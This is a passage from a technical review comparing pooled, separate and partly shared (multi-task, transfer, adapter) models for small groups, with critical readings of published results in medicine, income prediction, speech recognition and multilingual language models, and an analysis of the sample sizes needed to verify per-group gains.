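All four models had accuracy between 85.5% and 87%, barely above the roughly 85% that a model gets by classifying every post as non-toxic. The two multi-task versions have the same architecture, so most of the gap between them comes from the wrong labels. The comparison with separate networks is a fairer measure of what sharing contributes. Relative to those networks, recall rose by 5 to 8 points and precision fell by 1 to 3.

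This is weak evidence about small groups, because the men's branch had 26,439 training posts and the women's had 33,283. The models also need a label for whom a post is about at prediction time, which human annotators supplied in the experiment.

### Extra tasks for a single model

Some papers use multi-task learning to help small groups without treating the groups as tasks. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, train one classifier for everyone and add the task of reconstructing masked words or image patches from the same data. They also penalise the size of the last shared layer's outputs. Reconstruction is meant to discourage the model from relying on misleading cues, such as the background in a picture of a bird.

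Their groups are combinations of a label and an attribute, such as water birds on land. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, for the worst group when the analyst knows the groups in the validation data:

| Data | Standard training | With reconstruction and penalty | Group-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 61.3 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 67.6 | 69.7 | 78.0 |
| Birds | 85.4 | 87.5 | 93.9 |

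Group-DRO, a form of minimax training that uses group labels, did best on all three. Without a pretrained model, the method failed on the bird data, with a worst-group accuracy of 12.0%, while an existing method that retrains with more weight on misclassified cases reached 49.9%. These experiments don't test whether a small group gains from having its own head, because no group has one.

*Task Modeling* is closer to the grouping methods described earlier. It trains models on random subsets of other tasks, fits a linear model that predicts how much each subset helps a target task, and picks the best subset. On a tabular data set with 50 tasks, this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.03% over earlier methods on six target tasks.

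### Languages as groups

Multilingual language models share nearly all their parameters among languages with very unequal amounts of text, such as English and Swahili. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their formula for predicting a model's loss on one language gives tokens (words or pieces of words) from other languages a learned, reduced weight, much as Dwork and colleagues do with data from other groups. Including the other languages raised the formula's fit, $R^2$, from 0.70 to 0.98.

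To measure which languages help each other, the study compared models trained on equal parts of two languages with models trained on one. A score of zero means the second language neither helps nor hurts the first. Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so interference was common. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but Urdu and Pashto had significant negative scores with every other language. How much one language helped another didn't predict how much it was helped in return (the correlation over all pairs was −0.11). The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training data.

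Adding languages also uses up the model's capacity. Longpre and colleagues estimate that to serve four times as many languages without losing quality, a model must be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 32% less text, because text in the other languages partly makes up for the reduction. The need for a larger model fits Li and Oymak's point that a shared layer needs enough capacity for every group. These estimates assume that training samples every language equally, so they apply to models that already correct for unequal group sizes.

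The study also found that, for models with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning a general multilingual model on one language gave a lower loss than training from scratch up to a budget of 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Above that, training from scratch did better, and the researchers don't know why. Reaching that budget in a language with little text would require repeating the text many times, with diminishing gains.

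### Adapters for speakers and survey respondents

Katkov and Liotta (2026), in *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, tested whether a group needs an adapter of its own. They started from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and trained either one LoRA adapter on the pooled data of all selected speakers or one adapter per speaker. Each speaker supplied 80 or 200 recordings, depending on the data set. The table shows the word error rate of the version of Whisper called "small", in percent, averaged over five samples of speakers:

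| Data | No adapter | One pooled adapter | One adapter per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (volunteers) | 9.38 | 9.12 | 9.47 |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 5.54 | 5.59 | 5.51 |
| VoxPopuli (parliament) | 11.13 | 8.65 | 10.37 |

Across four model sizes and three data sets, the pooled adapter had lower error than the per-speaker adapter in 7 of 12 comparisons. Most differences were within the margin of error, but the two clear ones, both on VoxPopuli, favoured the pooled adapter. The per-speaker adapter also improved on the unadapted model on VoxPopuli, and a comparison between only those two could lead readers to credit the gain to personalisation. The experiment didn't combine a pooled adapter with a per-speaker one, which would be the closest match to a shared part plus a specific part.

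A small group can also reuse adapters trained on larger groups. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to predict how different populations answer questions about their values. It uses one small adapter for each demographic value, such as "female" or a particular country, and adds up the adapters that apply to a person. With 2 genders, 6 age bands and 50 countries, a separate adapter for every combination would require 600 adapters, but this method needs 58 and a shared one. The data on all women then help to predict the answers of older women in a small country. The shared adapter learns only the format of the survey, because its training examples have randomly chosen answers.

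On the World Values Survey, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.9 between predicted and real answer distributions, compared with 11.1 for a single ordinary adapter and 7.1 for the best of the other methods. It predicted individual answers about as accurately as the single adapter (48.4% compared with 48.1%), so the gain was in matching the spread of answers within a population. On a second survey collection, SocioBench, a competing method had a lower divergence with the same model, 5.5 compared with 6.1.

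## Comparisons on real data

A fair comparison trains a pooled model, separate models for each group and a multi-task model on the same people, then measures each model's error on new cases from every group. Few studies do all of this. The study with the largest reported gains, which used income data, also has the least believable results.

### Income by race and gender

Oneto and colleagues report the accuracy of all three kinds of model for each group in the Adult data. The third column below adds a baseline, the accuracy of predicting "low income" for everyone, calculated from the counts in the standard training file. The rows for men and women come from a separate experiment that grouped people by gender instead of race.

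| Group | People in training file | Always "low income" | Pooled | Separate | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 27,816 | 74.4 | 86.7 | 89.7 | 93.2 |
| Black | 3,124 | 87.6 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 92.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 65.2 | 92.1 |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 88.4 | 82.1 | 48.5 | 92.0 |
| Other | 271 | 90.8 | 81.2 | 47.5 | 92.1 |
| Men | 21,790 | 69.4 | 85.4 | 78.8 | 92.8 |
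| Women | 10,771 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 74.2 | 91.0 |

Several checks cast doubt on these numbers, although they appear to match the theory. Separate models get worse as the groups get smaller, the pooled model's accuracy is highest on the largest group, and the multi-task model is the most accurate for every group.

Only 25 of the 271 people labelled "Other" earn more than 50,000 dollars, so predicting low income for all of them is 90.8% accurate. For this group, the pooled model is 81.2% accurate and the separate model is 47.5% accurate. Always predicting low income also beats both models for Black people, American Indians and women. The multi-task model beats this constant prediction in every group, but its lead in the smallest group is 1.3 points, or about one person among the roughly 100 members of that group in the test set.

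Overfitting can't easily explain the separate models' low scores. Oneto and colleagues used cross-validated accuracy to choose the penalty strength from values up to a million. If the models have an unpenalised threshold, which the paper allows, a penalty that strong makes each separate model always predict its group's more common outcome. Those predictions would average 82.9% over the five racial groups, while the separate models in the table average 66.9%. The selection procedure could accept slightly lower accuracy for the sake of fairness, but only down to 97% of the best value.

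The result for men is just as odd. The separate model is 6.6 points less accurate than the pooled model, although men are two thirds of the data. Adult has 14 features, which become about 100 coefficients once each category has its own. With 21,790 men, the earlier formula for linear regression implies that overfitting adds about half a percent of the noise variance to the error. A model fitted only to men should therefore predict their incomes at least about as well as a shared one. Splitting the data by both race and gender gives a similar anomaly. One model for all White people is 89.7% accurate, but separate models for White men and White women, groups with thousands of members each, are 85.8% and 84.7% accurate.

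The multi-task scores are implausibly high, averaging about 93.1% accuracy when weighted by group size. The best of the 16 algorithms listed in the data set's documentation is about 86% accurate, and boosted decision trees usually reach about 87%. The multi-task model would make about half as many errors as these methods with only one linear model per group, even though boosted trees can also learn different rules for different races when race is among the features. Accuracy this high is often a sign of a mistake in the evaluation, such as test cases that were also in the training data, but nothing in the paper identifies one. Averaging the accuracy on high earners and low earners would not explain the scores either, because other methods score lower on that measure too.

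The reported size of the test set is also puzzling. The standard files contain 32,561 training and 16,281 test cases, or 30,162 and 15,060 without the records that have missing values. Oneto and colleagues report 32,561 and 12,661. These add up to 45,222, the total for the cleaned files, but the training figure is from the uncleaned ones. The paper's accuracies don't quite match either. The pooled model's scores for the five racial groups average 83.2%, but the table of complete results gives 80.3% for the same setting and 83.2% for a version that includes race as a feature.

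The second data set, COMPAS, covers more than 10,000 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the outcome is violent reoffending within two years. It has six racial groups, and 51% of the defendants are African-American. Yet the average accuracies by race are almost the same as on Adult: 80.2% and 80.3% for the pooled model, 67.3% and 67.4% for separate models, and 91.7% and 91.8% for the multi-task model. The paper reports two accuracies for each of 16 versions of the experiment, with and without fairness constraints and other options. None of these 32 accuracies differs by more than 0.4 points between the data sets. When the groups are men and women, the pooled model's accuracy differs by 4.1 points between the data sets.

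Two unrelated data sets are unlikely to give such similar results 32 times. The table may show the results for one data set in both halves, in which case the paper has no usable results by race for the other. The order of the separate models' scores still fits the theory of overfitting, but the experiment can't show how much a small group gains from multi-task learning, or whether it gains anything over a well-tuned pooled model.

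### Three cancers and the pretrained lasso

Craig and colleagues tested their pretrained lasso on 714 patients with pancreatic, prostate or stomach cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data. The models used the activity of 2,000 genes to predict how long patients would stay free of disease. Of the 714 patients, 160 had a recurrence or other event. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the patients and tested them on the rest.

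They scored the models with the C-index, which is the share of patient pairs in which the model assigned the higher risk to the patient whose event came first. It counts only pairs for which the data show that order. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Cancer | Patients | Overall model | Separate lasso | Pretrained lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
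| Stomach | 258 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Prostate | 384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All together | 714 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The gain is large only for the smallest group, as we would expect if small groups benefit most from sharing. But a fifth of 72 patients is about 14. If events were as common among them as in the whole data set, about three had one, which gives at most 36 pairs to compare. The difference between 0.53 and 0.76 is therefore about eight pairs, and a single patient could account for it.

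For prostate cancer, pretraining did no better than a separate lasso. For stomach cancer, no model did better than guessing. The overall model scored 0.62 on all patients together but at most 0.52 within any one cancer, so it mostly learned which cancers have worse outcomes. Craig and colleagues chose the 2,000 genes by their association with the outcome. They describe this step before the split into training and test sets, so the test patients' outcomes may have influenced the choice and made all the scores too high.

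The separate lasso kept only one gene for pancreatic cancer, while the pretrained model used 22. With so few patients, cross-validation often selects an almost empty model, and pretraining can then help identify which genes to include.

In the Genentech study that prompted the method, pooled and separate models did about equally well across ten cancers. This result is less dramatic but probably more typical.

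### Subgroups within one disease

On three medical data sets, Dondelinger and Mukherjee compared a pooled lasso, separate lassos and their own joint method, which penalises differences between the groups' coefficients. They show most of their results in plots, without exact numbers.

The first dataset has 767 people in four groups: cognitively normal, early mild impairment, late mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. Each method predicted how fast a person's score on a memory and thinking test would change over two years, using clinical information and 20,000 genetic variants. The joint method had clearly lower errors than the pooled model, especially for people with Alzheimer's disease. Separate models did so badly that the plots leave them out. The researchers chose the variants by how well they fitted the outcomes in the training set. They acknowledge that this biases the analysis, although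 every method used the same variants.

The second data set has about 500 cancer cell lines (tumour cells grown in the laboratory), grouped by cancer type. The task was to predict how strongly 24 drugs act on the cells, using about 20,000 genes. For most drugs, the joint method did better than the pooled model or about as well. The researchers break down the results by cancer type for two drugs. For PD-0332991, the joint method was mostly the best of the three methods. For PLX4720, the pooled model was best, though the joint method came close in most cancer types.

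The last data set has 615 features for 2,393 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The models predicted how fast patients would decline between months 3 and 12 of a clinical trial. The joint method did modestly better than the pooled model, and separate models did worse than both. Two of the three groups differ only in whether the patient's score on the disease scale was falling or rising. If the researchers measured this slope over the same months that the model predicts, the group label contains part of the answer. This wouldn't directly explain the largest gain, which was in the remaining group.

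In these experiments, sharing beat separate training wherever the groups were small compared with the number of features. Whether partial sharing beat full pooling depended on the outcome being predicted, even for the same cell lines. Dondelinger and Mukherjee used the same penalty strengths for all groups and suggest that the strengths may need to depend on group size when the sizes differ widely.

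### Intensive care units

Suresh, Gong and Guttag (2018), in *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning*, used the records of 32,686 intensive-care patients from the public database MIMIC-III. They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements hour by hour, on the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital from hour 36 onward. They also counted an order not to resuscitate, or to give only comfort care, as a death.

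In one experiment the groups were the five care units. The multi-task network had a shared recurrent layer and separate output weights for each unit. The pooled network had one set of output weights, and the researchers tried a wider range of layer sizes for it so that it wouldn't be at a disadvantage. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived.

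| Unit | Patients | Deaths | Pooled | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma surgery | 4,239 | 283 | 0.846 | 0.869 |
| Coronary care | 4,905 | 339 | 0.862 | 0.861 |
| Surgery | 5,178 | 397 | 0.839 | 0.855 |
| Recovery after heart surgery | 6,969 | 137 | 0.849 | 0.867 |
| General medicine | 11,395 | 1,118 | 0.814 | 0.832 |
| Average over units | | | 0.842 | 0.857 |

The multi-task model gained about 0.02 in four of the five units, and the gain doesn't depend much on unit size. The researchers left separate networks out of the tables because they were significantly worse in every case, even though each unit had at least 4,000 patients. But when the outcome is rare, the number of deaths is a better guide to how much a model can learn, and the heart surgery unit had only 137.

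The second experiment used the first 48 hours to predict deaths from hour 72 onward, and this time the pooled model did better. Its AUC, averaged over units, was 0.859, compared with 0.839 for the multi-task model. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the unit becomes less informative about patients as their stay goes on, and that data become sparser after the routine tests of the first day. They also used an algorithm to group patients by their early measurements. These groups gave a gain similar to that from the care units at 24 hours (0.823 compared with 0.809) but none at 48 hours.

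The significance tests used 100 resamples of a single test set. This treats the resamples as new evidence, so it can make tiny differences look significant, such as the pooled model's "significant" advantage of 0.001 in coronary care. The test set had only about 27 deaths from the heart surgery unit, so the standard error of each AUC there is about 0.05. Retraining each network from different starting weights would have been a better check.

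### Cancer patients of different ancestry

The largest comparison by number of tasks is in *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities* (Gao and Cui, 2020). Gao and Cui used TCGA data on cancer patients of European and African descent to predict whether a patient's survival or time without progression would exceed a threshold. Combining 40 cancers and groups of cancers with two kinds of molecular data, four outcomes and five thresholds gave 1,600 possible tasks, of which 447 had at least five African American patients on each side of the threshold. They kept the 224 on which a pooled neural network had an AUC above 0.65.

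African Americans made up a median of 12% of the patients in these tasks. The third approach, transfer learning, trains a network on European Americans and then adapts it to African Americans.

| Training | Mean AUC, European Americans | Mean AUC, African Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Separate | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Transfer | | 0.69 |

Separate models had a lower AUC than the pooled model, by 0.09 for the small group and 0.02 for the large one. The theory of overfitting predicts this pattern, which is far more believable than the collapse on the Adult data.

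The advantage of transfer over pooling is much less certain. Gao and Cui tried three transfer methods on each task and reported the best AUC. If the three had the same true performance and chance errors with a standard deviation of 0.025, picking the best would add about 0.02 on average, which is the entire gain. Transfer also used all the European American patients in its first stage of training, whereas the pooled model trained on only two thirds of them because cross-validation held back the rest. However, choosing tasks on which the pooled model did well favors pooling.

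The 224 tasks also reuse many of the same patients, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence. The smallest tasks have only five patients on one side of the threshold, which leaves one or two in each test fold.

Gao and Cui also fitted a logistic regression to each ancestry group and found a median correlation of 0.04 between the two groups' coefficients. They interpret this as a difference in how the features relate to the outcome. But a logistic regression with about 200 features and a few dozen patients or fewer gives coefficients that are mostly noise, so the correlation would be close to zero even if the two groups had identical true coefficients.

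Gao and Cui (2024), in *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries*, used much larger groups and predicted who had a disease from genetic variants and clinical information:

| Disease | European ancestry | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 17,782 | 2,164 East Asian |
| Prostate cancer | 48,213 | 3,248 African American |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5,011 | 2,318 Latin American |
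| Alzheimer's disease | 5,011 | 1,503 African American |

Training neural networks on Europeans and then fine-tuning them on each smaller group significantly improved predictions for the smaller groups. Transfer between linear models didn't produce comparable gains. A selection step had already cut the genetic data to at most 1,000 variants, so these groups had more people than features and needed less help from other groups than the cancer patients in the 2020 study.

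In *Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities*, Kumar and Cui (2026) ran simulations that help interpret these results. They varied the smaller group's share of 100,000 people and the correlation between the two groups' genetic effects. The pooled model put the smaller group at a disadvantage unless the groups were the same size or had identical effects. The disadvantage of separate models depended only on group size. Transfer beat both in most settings, but even the smallest simulated group had 10,000 people.

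### Recent tests on small groups

In *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups*, Li and Cui (2026) replaced ancestry group labels with a continuous measure based on genetic similarity. They predicted two outcomes, death and disease progression within two years, for patients with breast, kidney or uterine cancer. Combining the cancers and outcomes with three kinds of molecular data gave 18 tasks, and they tested all models on patients of African ancestry. Each model used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. It takes a set of labelled patients as input and makes predictions for new ones without further training.

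The models differed only in which patients they received:

- All the training patients of African ancestry. This version had the highest mean AUC on 6 tasks.
- The 100 patients genetically closest to the new patient, of either African or European ancestry. It was best on 2 tasks.
- The same 100 patients plus others with similar molecular data and outcomes. It was best on 10 tasks.

Averaged over the 18 tasks, the AUC was 0.67 for the group-only model, 0.66 for the nearest-neighbour model and 0.69 with borrowing. The gain from borrowing, about 0.02, is close to what Gao and Cui found in 2020, but it ranged from +0.15 on one kidney cancer task to −0.07 on one uterine cancer task. Across 30 random splits of the same patients, the AUCs had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.19. Li and Cui prove that, with unlimited data, a model that uses the exact position on the ancestry scale can't do worse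 than one that uses a group label. But their nearest-neighbour model had a lower average AUC than the group-only model, perhaps because its 100 patients were too few or too mixed. Li and Cui had no fully pooled model, so their study doesn't show whether borrowing from selected patients is better than using everyone.

*Multivariate and Online Transfer Learning with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) predicts several outcomes at once for two target groups, Asian participants (105 training cases) and Native American and Alaska Native participants (15 training cases). The baseline was a linear model with a squared penalty, trained only on the target group. With Black participants as the source, the multivariate transfer methods all had lower errors than the baseline for Asian participants, but a method that handled one outcome at a time did worse. The biggest improvements were for Native American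 and Alaska Native participants, the smallest group. Each fold trained on only 10% of the data, so the test sets were much larger than the training sets, which makes this comparison more reliable than those with a dozen test patients.

Transfer between cancers can also do harm. *Cross-cancer homologous recombination deficiency prediction from whole slide images using transfer learning* trains a model to detect a DNA repair defect in microscope images of breast tumours, then fine-tunes it on other cancers. In two sets of patients with lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.69 and from 0.69 to 0.74. For sarcoma, it rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. In six other sets, from bladder, head and neck, ovarian, stomach and squamous lung cancers, models trained without the breast cancer data were significantly better. The researchers conclude that transfer helps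 only when the cancers share relevant biology. Transfer helped in one type of lung cancer and hurt in another, so the organ alone is a poor guide to which groups should share parameters.

### The results side by side

"Partly shared" covers multi-task, joint, pretrained and transfer models. Scores are C-index or AUC except for Adult, where they are accuracy in percent. The figures for Li and Cui are averages over their 18 tasks.

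| Study | Group and size | Pooled | Separate | Partly shared | Best, and margin over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneto and colleagues | "Other" race, 271 in training file | 81.2 | 47.5 | 92.1 | Partly shared by 10.9 points, not credible |
| Craig and colleagues | Pancreatic cancer, 72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.76 | Partly shared by 0.23, about 14 test patients |
| Craig and colleagues | Stomach cancer, 258 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.49 | None better than guessing |
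| Craig and colleagues | Prostate cancer, 384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Tie between separate and partly shared |
| Dondelinger and Mukherjee | Four stages of cognitive decline, 767 in total | middle | worst | best | Partly shared, margin only in plots |
| Suresh and colleagues, 24 hours | Trauma surgery unit, 4,239 | 0.846 | worse | 0.869 | Partly shared by 0.02 |
| Suresh and colleagues, 48 hours | Average over five units | 0.859 | worse | 0.839 | Pooled by 0.02 |
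| Gao and Cui, 2020 | African Americans, median 12% of patients | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.69 | Partly shared by 0.02, within selection bias |
| Li and Cui | Patients of African ancestry | not tested | 0.67 | 0.69 | Partly shared by 0.02, best on 10 of 18 tasks |
| *Cross-cancer homologous recombination deficiency prediction from whole slide images using transfer learning* | Lung adenocarcinoma, first set | not compared | 0.65 | 0.69 | Partly shared by 0.04, but separate won in six other sets |

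## Measuring whether a small group gains

Many of the margins in these comparisons are about 0.02, and they were measured on small groups. A group too small to train its own model is usually also too small to reliably test which model works best for it.

### How many test cases a comparison needs

If a model predicts correctly for a share $p$ of a group, its measured accuracy on $n$ new cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With an accuracy of 85% and 60 test cases, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 94%.

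Comparing two models on the same people takes fewer cases, because the models share most of their successes and failures. Let $q$ be the share of cases on which exactly one of the two models is right, and $\Delta$ the true difference in accuracy. The measured difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{q/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the analyst needs about

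$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, q}{\Delta^2}$$

test cases. For a difference of 2 points between models that differ in correctness on 10% of cases, this gives $7.84 \times 0.1/0.0004$, or about 2,000. If each model had its own test sample, each sample would need about 4,700.

| Cases on which only one model is right | 1-point difference | 2-point difference | 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
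| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 155 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 630 |

These are test cases from the small group alone. With 60 of them and $q = 10\%$, only about six cases distinguish the models. An exact test needs at least six such cases, all favouring the same model, to reach the 5% level. If one model is truly 2 points better, the worse one will score higher in about 24% of test sets, and the two will tie in another 15%. The pancreatic cancer result is even weaker evidence because it comes from only about 14 test patients.

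Large differences between the models' errors are much easier to detect. In the two-group example with 900 and 100 people, about 50 new minority cases are enough to show that the pooled model beats the minority's own model when $D = 0$, and about 60 to show the reverse when $D = 4$. At $D = 1$, where the two models' excess errors are 0.87 and 1.02, the analyst would need nearly 4,000. But choosing the wrong model at $D = 1$ adds little to the minority's error, so the shortage of data is a bigger problem for proving a gain than for picking a reasonable model.

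### Choosing the amount of sharing

Analysts usually set the strength of sharing by validation, so the same noise affects the model. Suppose the hospital uses one tuning number for all three cancers and averages the validation error over patients. A setting that cuts the rare cancer's error by 20 points lowers the average by only 0.2 points. A setting that cuts the breast cancer error by 0.4 points lowers the average by 0.24, so the hospital would choose the second setting.

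Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, give an example with 60 people in group A and 75 in group B, where a model can use only one of two medical tests. A model that ignores group membership makes 20 errors in each group. A model that uses group membership makes 20 errors in A and 5 in B with the first test, and 10 in A and 20 in B with the second. If the test is chosen to minimize total errors, it will be the first (25 errors against 30), so group A gains nothing, although the second test would have halved its errors.

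Averaging the validation error over cancers gives the rare cancer a third of the weight, but makes the choice of settings noisier. If exactly one of two settings is right for 10% of patients, the standard error of the difference between their error rates is 0.3 percentage points when averaged over patients and 1.1 when averaged over cancers. Nearly all of the 1.1 comes from the 100 patients with the rare cancer.

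Choosing a separate tuning parameter for each cancer is noisier still, with a standard error of 3.2 points for the rare cancer. Picking the setting with the lowest validation error also biases that error downward. If ten settings are equally good and each validation error is off by an independent 2 points or so, the lowest will be about 3 points too low on average. Neighbouring settings have correlated errors, which reduces this bias. Nested cross-validation avoids it by testing the chosen model on people who weren't used to choose it, but this leaves even fewer people for each step.

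Repeated cross-validation averages results over several splits of the same data, which reduces the noise from the choice of split but not the noise from having only 100 patients. Suppose a single run has a standard deviation of 4 points and the correlation between runs is 0.8. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation only to 3.6 points, and further runs hardly help. Ten runs of tenfold cross-validation over 25 settings require 2,500 fits.

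Another remedy is to estimate the amount of sharing from all the groups together. This is possible in the shared-and-specific model with equal weight per person, because a single number $m$ sets how much each group borrows. The estimate assumes that the rare cancer differs from the shared part about as much as the other cancers do. If it doesn't, methods that adapt to unrelated groups reduce the harm.

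Pooling also works poorly with few groups because the variance between groups is hard to estimate. Even if the analyst knew one coefficient exactly in each of $k$ groups, the estimated variance would have a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$ for normally distributed coefficients, which is 100% for three groups and 32% for 20. Assuming the same variance for many coefficients makes the estimate more precise. The hospital could also pool only across blood cancers, which are probably more alike, but there are fewer of them.

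A change made for numerical stability can also determine whether an objective weights people or groups equally. In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) start with an objective that averages gains over groups. Dividing by the size of a small group makes training unstable, so they divide by the total number of people instead. This weights each group's gain in proportion to the group's size.

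### Preference guarantees

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, propose a minimum standard for giving groups different models. Write $R_z(h)$ for the error rate of classifier $h$ on new people from group $z$, $h_0$ for the pooled model and $h_z$ for the group's own. The standard has two conditions:

- Rationality: $R_z(h_z) \le R_z(h_0)$, so each group does at least as well with its own model as with the pooled one.
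- Envy-freeness: $R_z(h_z) \le R_z(h_{z'})$ for every other group $z'$, so no group would do better with another group's model.

If both conditions hold and people want accurate predictions, no group has a reason to hide or misreport its membership. The conditions don't require equal accuracy across groups.

Separate classifiers that minimise the number of training errors always meet both conditions on the training data, because each is the best available for its own group's cases. To guarantee them on new cases, Ustun and colleagues prove that it is enough for every group to have at least

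$$n_z \ge \frac{64\ln|\mathcal{H}| + 4\ln(2k^2/\delta)}{\hat\epsilon_z^2}$$

people, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate classifiers, $k$ the number of groups, $\delta$ the probability of failure and $\hat\epsilon_z$ the group's smallest advantage on the training data. With a million candidates, three groups, $\delta = 0.05$ and an advantage of 2 points, that is about 2.3 million people per group. The bound is far too loose to use as a sample-size rule.

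Their algorithm therefore relies on held-out data. It starts with the pooled model and repeatedly splits the population by one attribute at a time, for example by sex and then, among women, by age. Some groups therefore still share a model. The algorithm then discards any set of models that significantly violates either condition in a McNemar test, which uses only the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong.

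The test assumes that the group is well served unless the data show otherwise. On the Adult data, the algorithm ended with nine models for 12 groups, which requires 108 tests. If the tests share a 10% significance level equally, finding a violation takes at least 11 distinguishing cases, all against the group's assigned model, so the test can't find one for a group with only six such cases. Ustun and colleagues also describe the reverse test, which keeps the pooled model until there is enough evidence for a separate one. Under that test, a small group would almost always stay with the pooled model. For such a group, the result therefore depends largely on which default the test uses.

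On five data sets, the version of the algorithm that directly minimises training errors had no significant violations on test data, while separate logistic regressions for every combination of attributes had five violations. The gains may be overstated, however. The Adult files contain 48,842 records, but the experiment used 49,440, so the step that balanced the outcomes within groups probably added copies. If it added them before the data were split, some test cases were also in the training data.

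A later test found smaller gains from separate models. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) trained a separate classifier for each group on features from a pooled network. This worked well when the groups were balanced, but on Ham10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, the separate classifiers did not beat the pooled model, whether the groups were defined by gender or age. The selection rule therefore kept the pooled model for everyone.

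### Groups that lose from personalisation

Suriyakumar and colleagues applied the two conditions to clinical models that use group attributes. They compared each model with a generic model trained without those attributes, on six data sets with four or six groups each. The table shows the number of groups for which a logistic regression with group attributes had a higher test error than the generic model, significant at the 10% level.

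| Data set | People | Groups | One indicator per attribute | One indicator per combined group | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Cardio (eICU) | 1,341 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cardio (MIMIC) | 5,289 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 181 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mortality | 25,366 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SAPS (intensive care) | 7,797 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 28 | 13 | 10 | 7 |

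If no group were harmed, tests at this level would flag about three of the 28. The counts are still uncertain. For the first method, the paper reports harm on four data sets in its text but five in its table. For sleep apnea, the table lists six groups that gained and four that lost, although there are only six groups. The paper's formula for the test also swaps the null and alternative hypotheses. The heart data set has about 36 test cases across four groups, so a significant result there depends on very few people.

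A model that uses group attributes can harm a group if it is too simple to represent combinations of those attributes. In a constructed example, 24 young women and 27 old men are all healthy, while 25 young men and 25 old women are all ill. A generic model, which ignores sex and age, predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. A linear model with one indicator for sex and one for age makes 24 errors, but it misclassifies all the young women, whom the generic model classified correctly. A separate indicator for each of the four groups would remove every error.

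The paper also examines 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, grouped by sex and race. Using both attributes lowered the overall test error by 1.4 points, to 27.1%, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" category. Giving these two groups the generic model avoids these increases. Choosing the best of the generic, personalised and separate models for each group appears to reduce error much more, including by 33 points for Black women. But the test set had only about 413 patients in six groups, and choosing and evaluating models on the same patients would exaggerate these reductions.

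### Limits on verifying a gain for every group

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, define the benefit of personalisation as the smallest gain in any group:

$$\gamma = \min_s \big[R_s(h_0) - R_s(h_p)\big],$$

where $h_p$ is the personalised model. In their example from the Adult data, three attributes lowered the overall error on 24,720 held-out records from 19.5% to 19.3%, but raised it in six of eight groups. The largest loss, 2.8 points among 667 non-white men, amounts to about 19 people. Four of the other losses amount to between 3 and 7 people each.

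The smallest of several noisy estimates of gain also tends to be too low. If eight groups each truly gained 1 point and every estimate had a standard error of 2 points, the smallest estimate would average about −1.8 points. An analyst relying on it would often report harm even though every group had gained.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ask whether any test can distinguish a model that harms some group from one that improves every group by at least $\varepsilon$. With $d$ groups of $m$ test cases each, they prove that the worst-case error of any test is at least

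$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,(1+4\varepsilon^2)^{m/2}.$$

The paper defines this error as the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates. But its bound can exceed 50%, even though always giving the same answer achieves an average of 50%. The bound makes sense for the sum of the two rates, which is 100% for guessing. With 8 billion people and $\varepsilon$ equal to 1 point, the bound is 13% for 18 yes-or-no attributes and 97% for 19. With 50,000 records, the paper's limit is three attributes.

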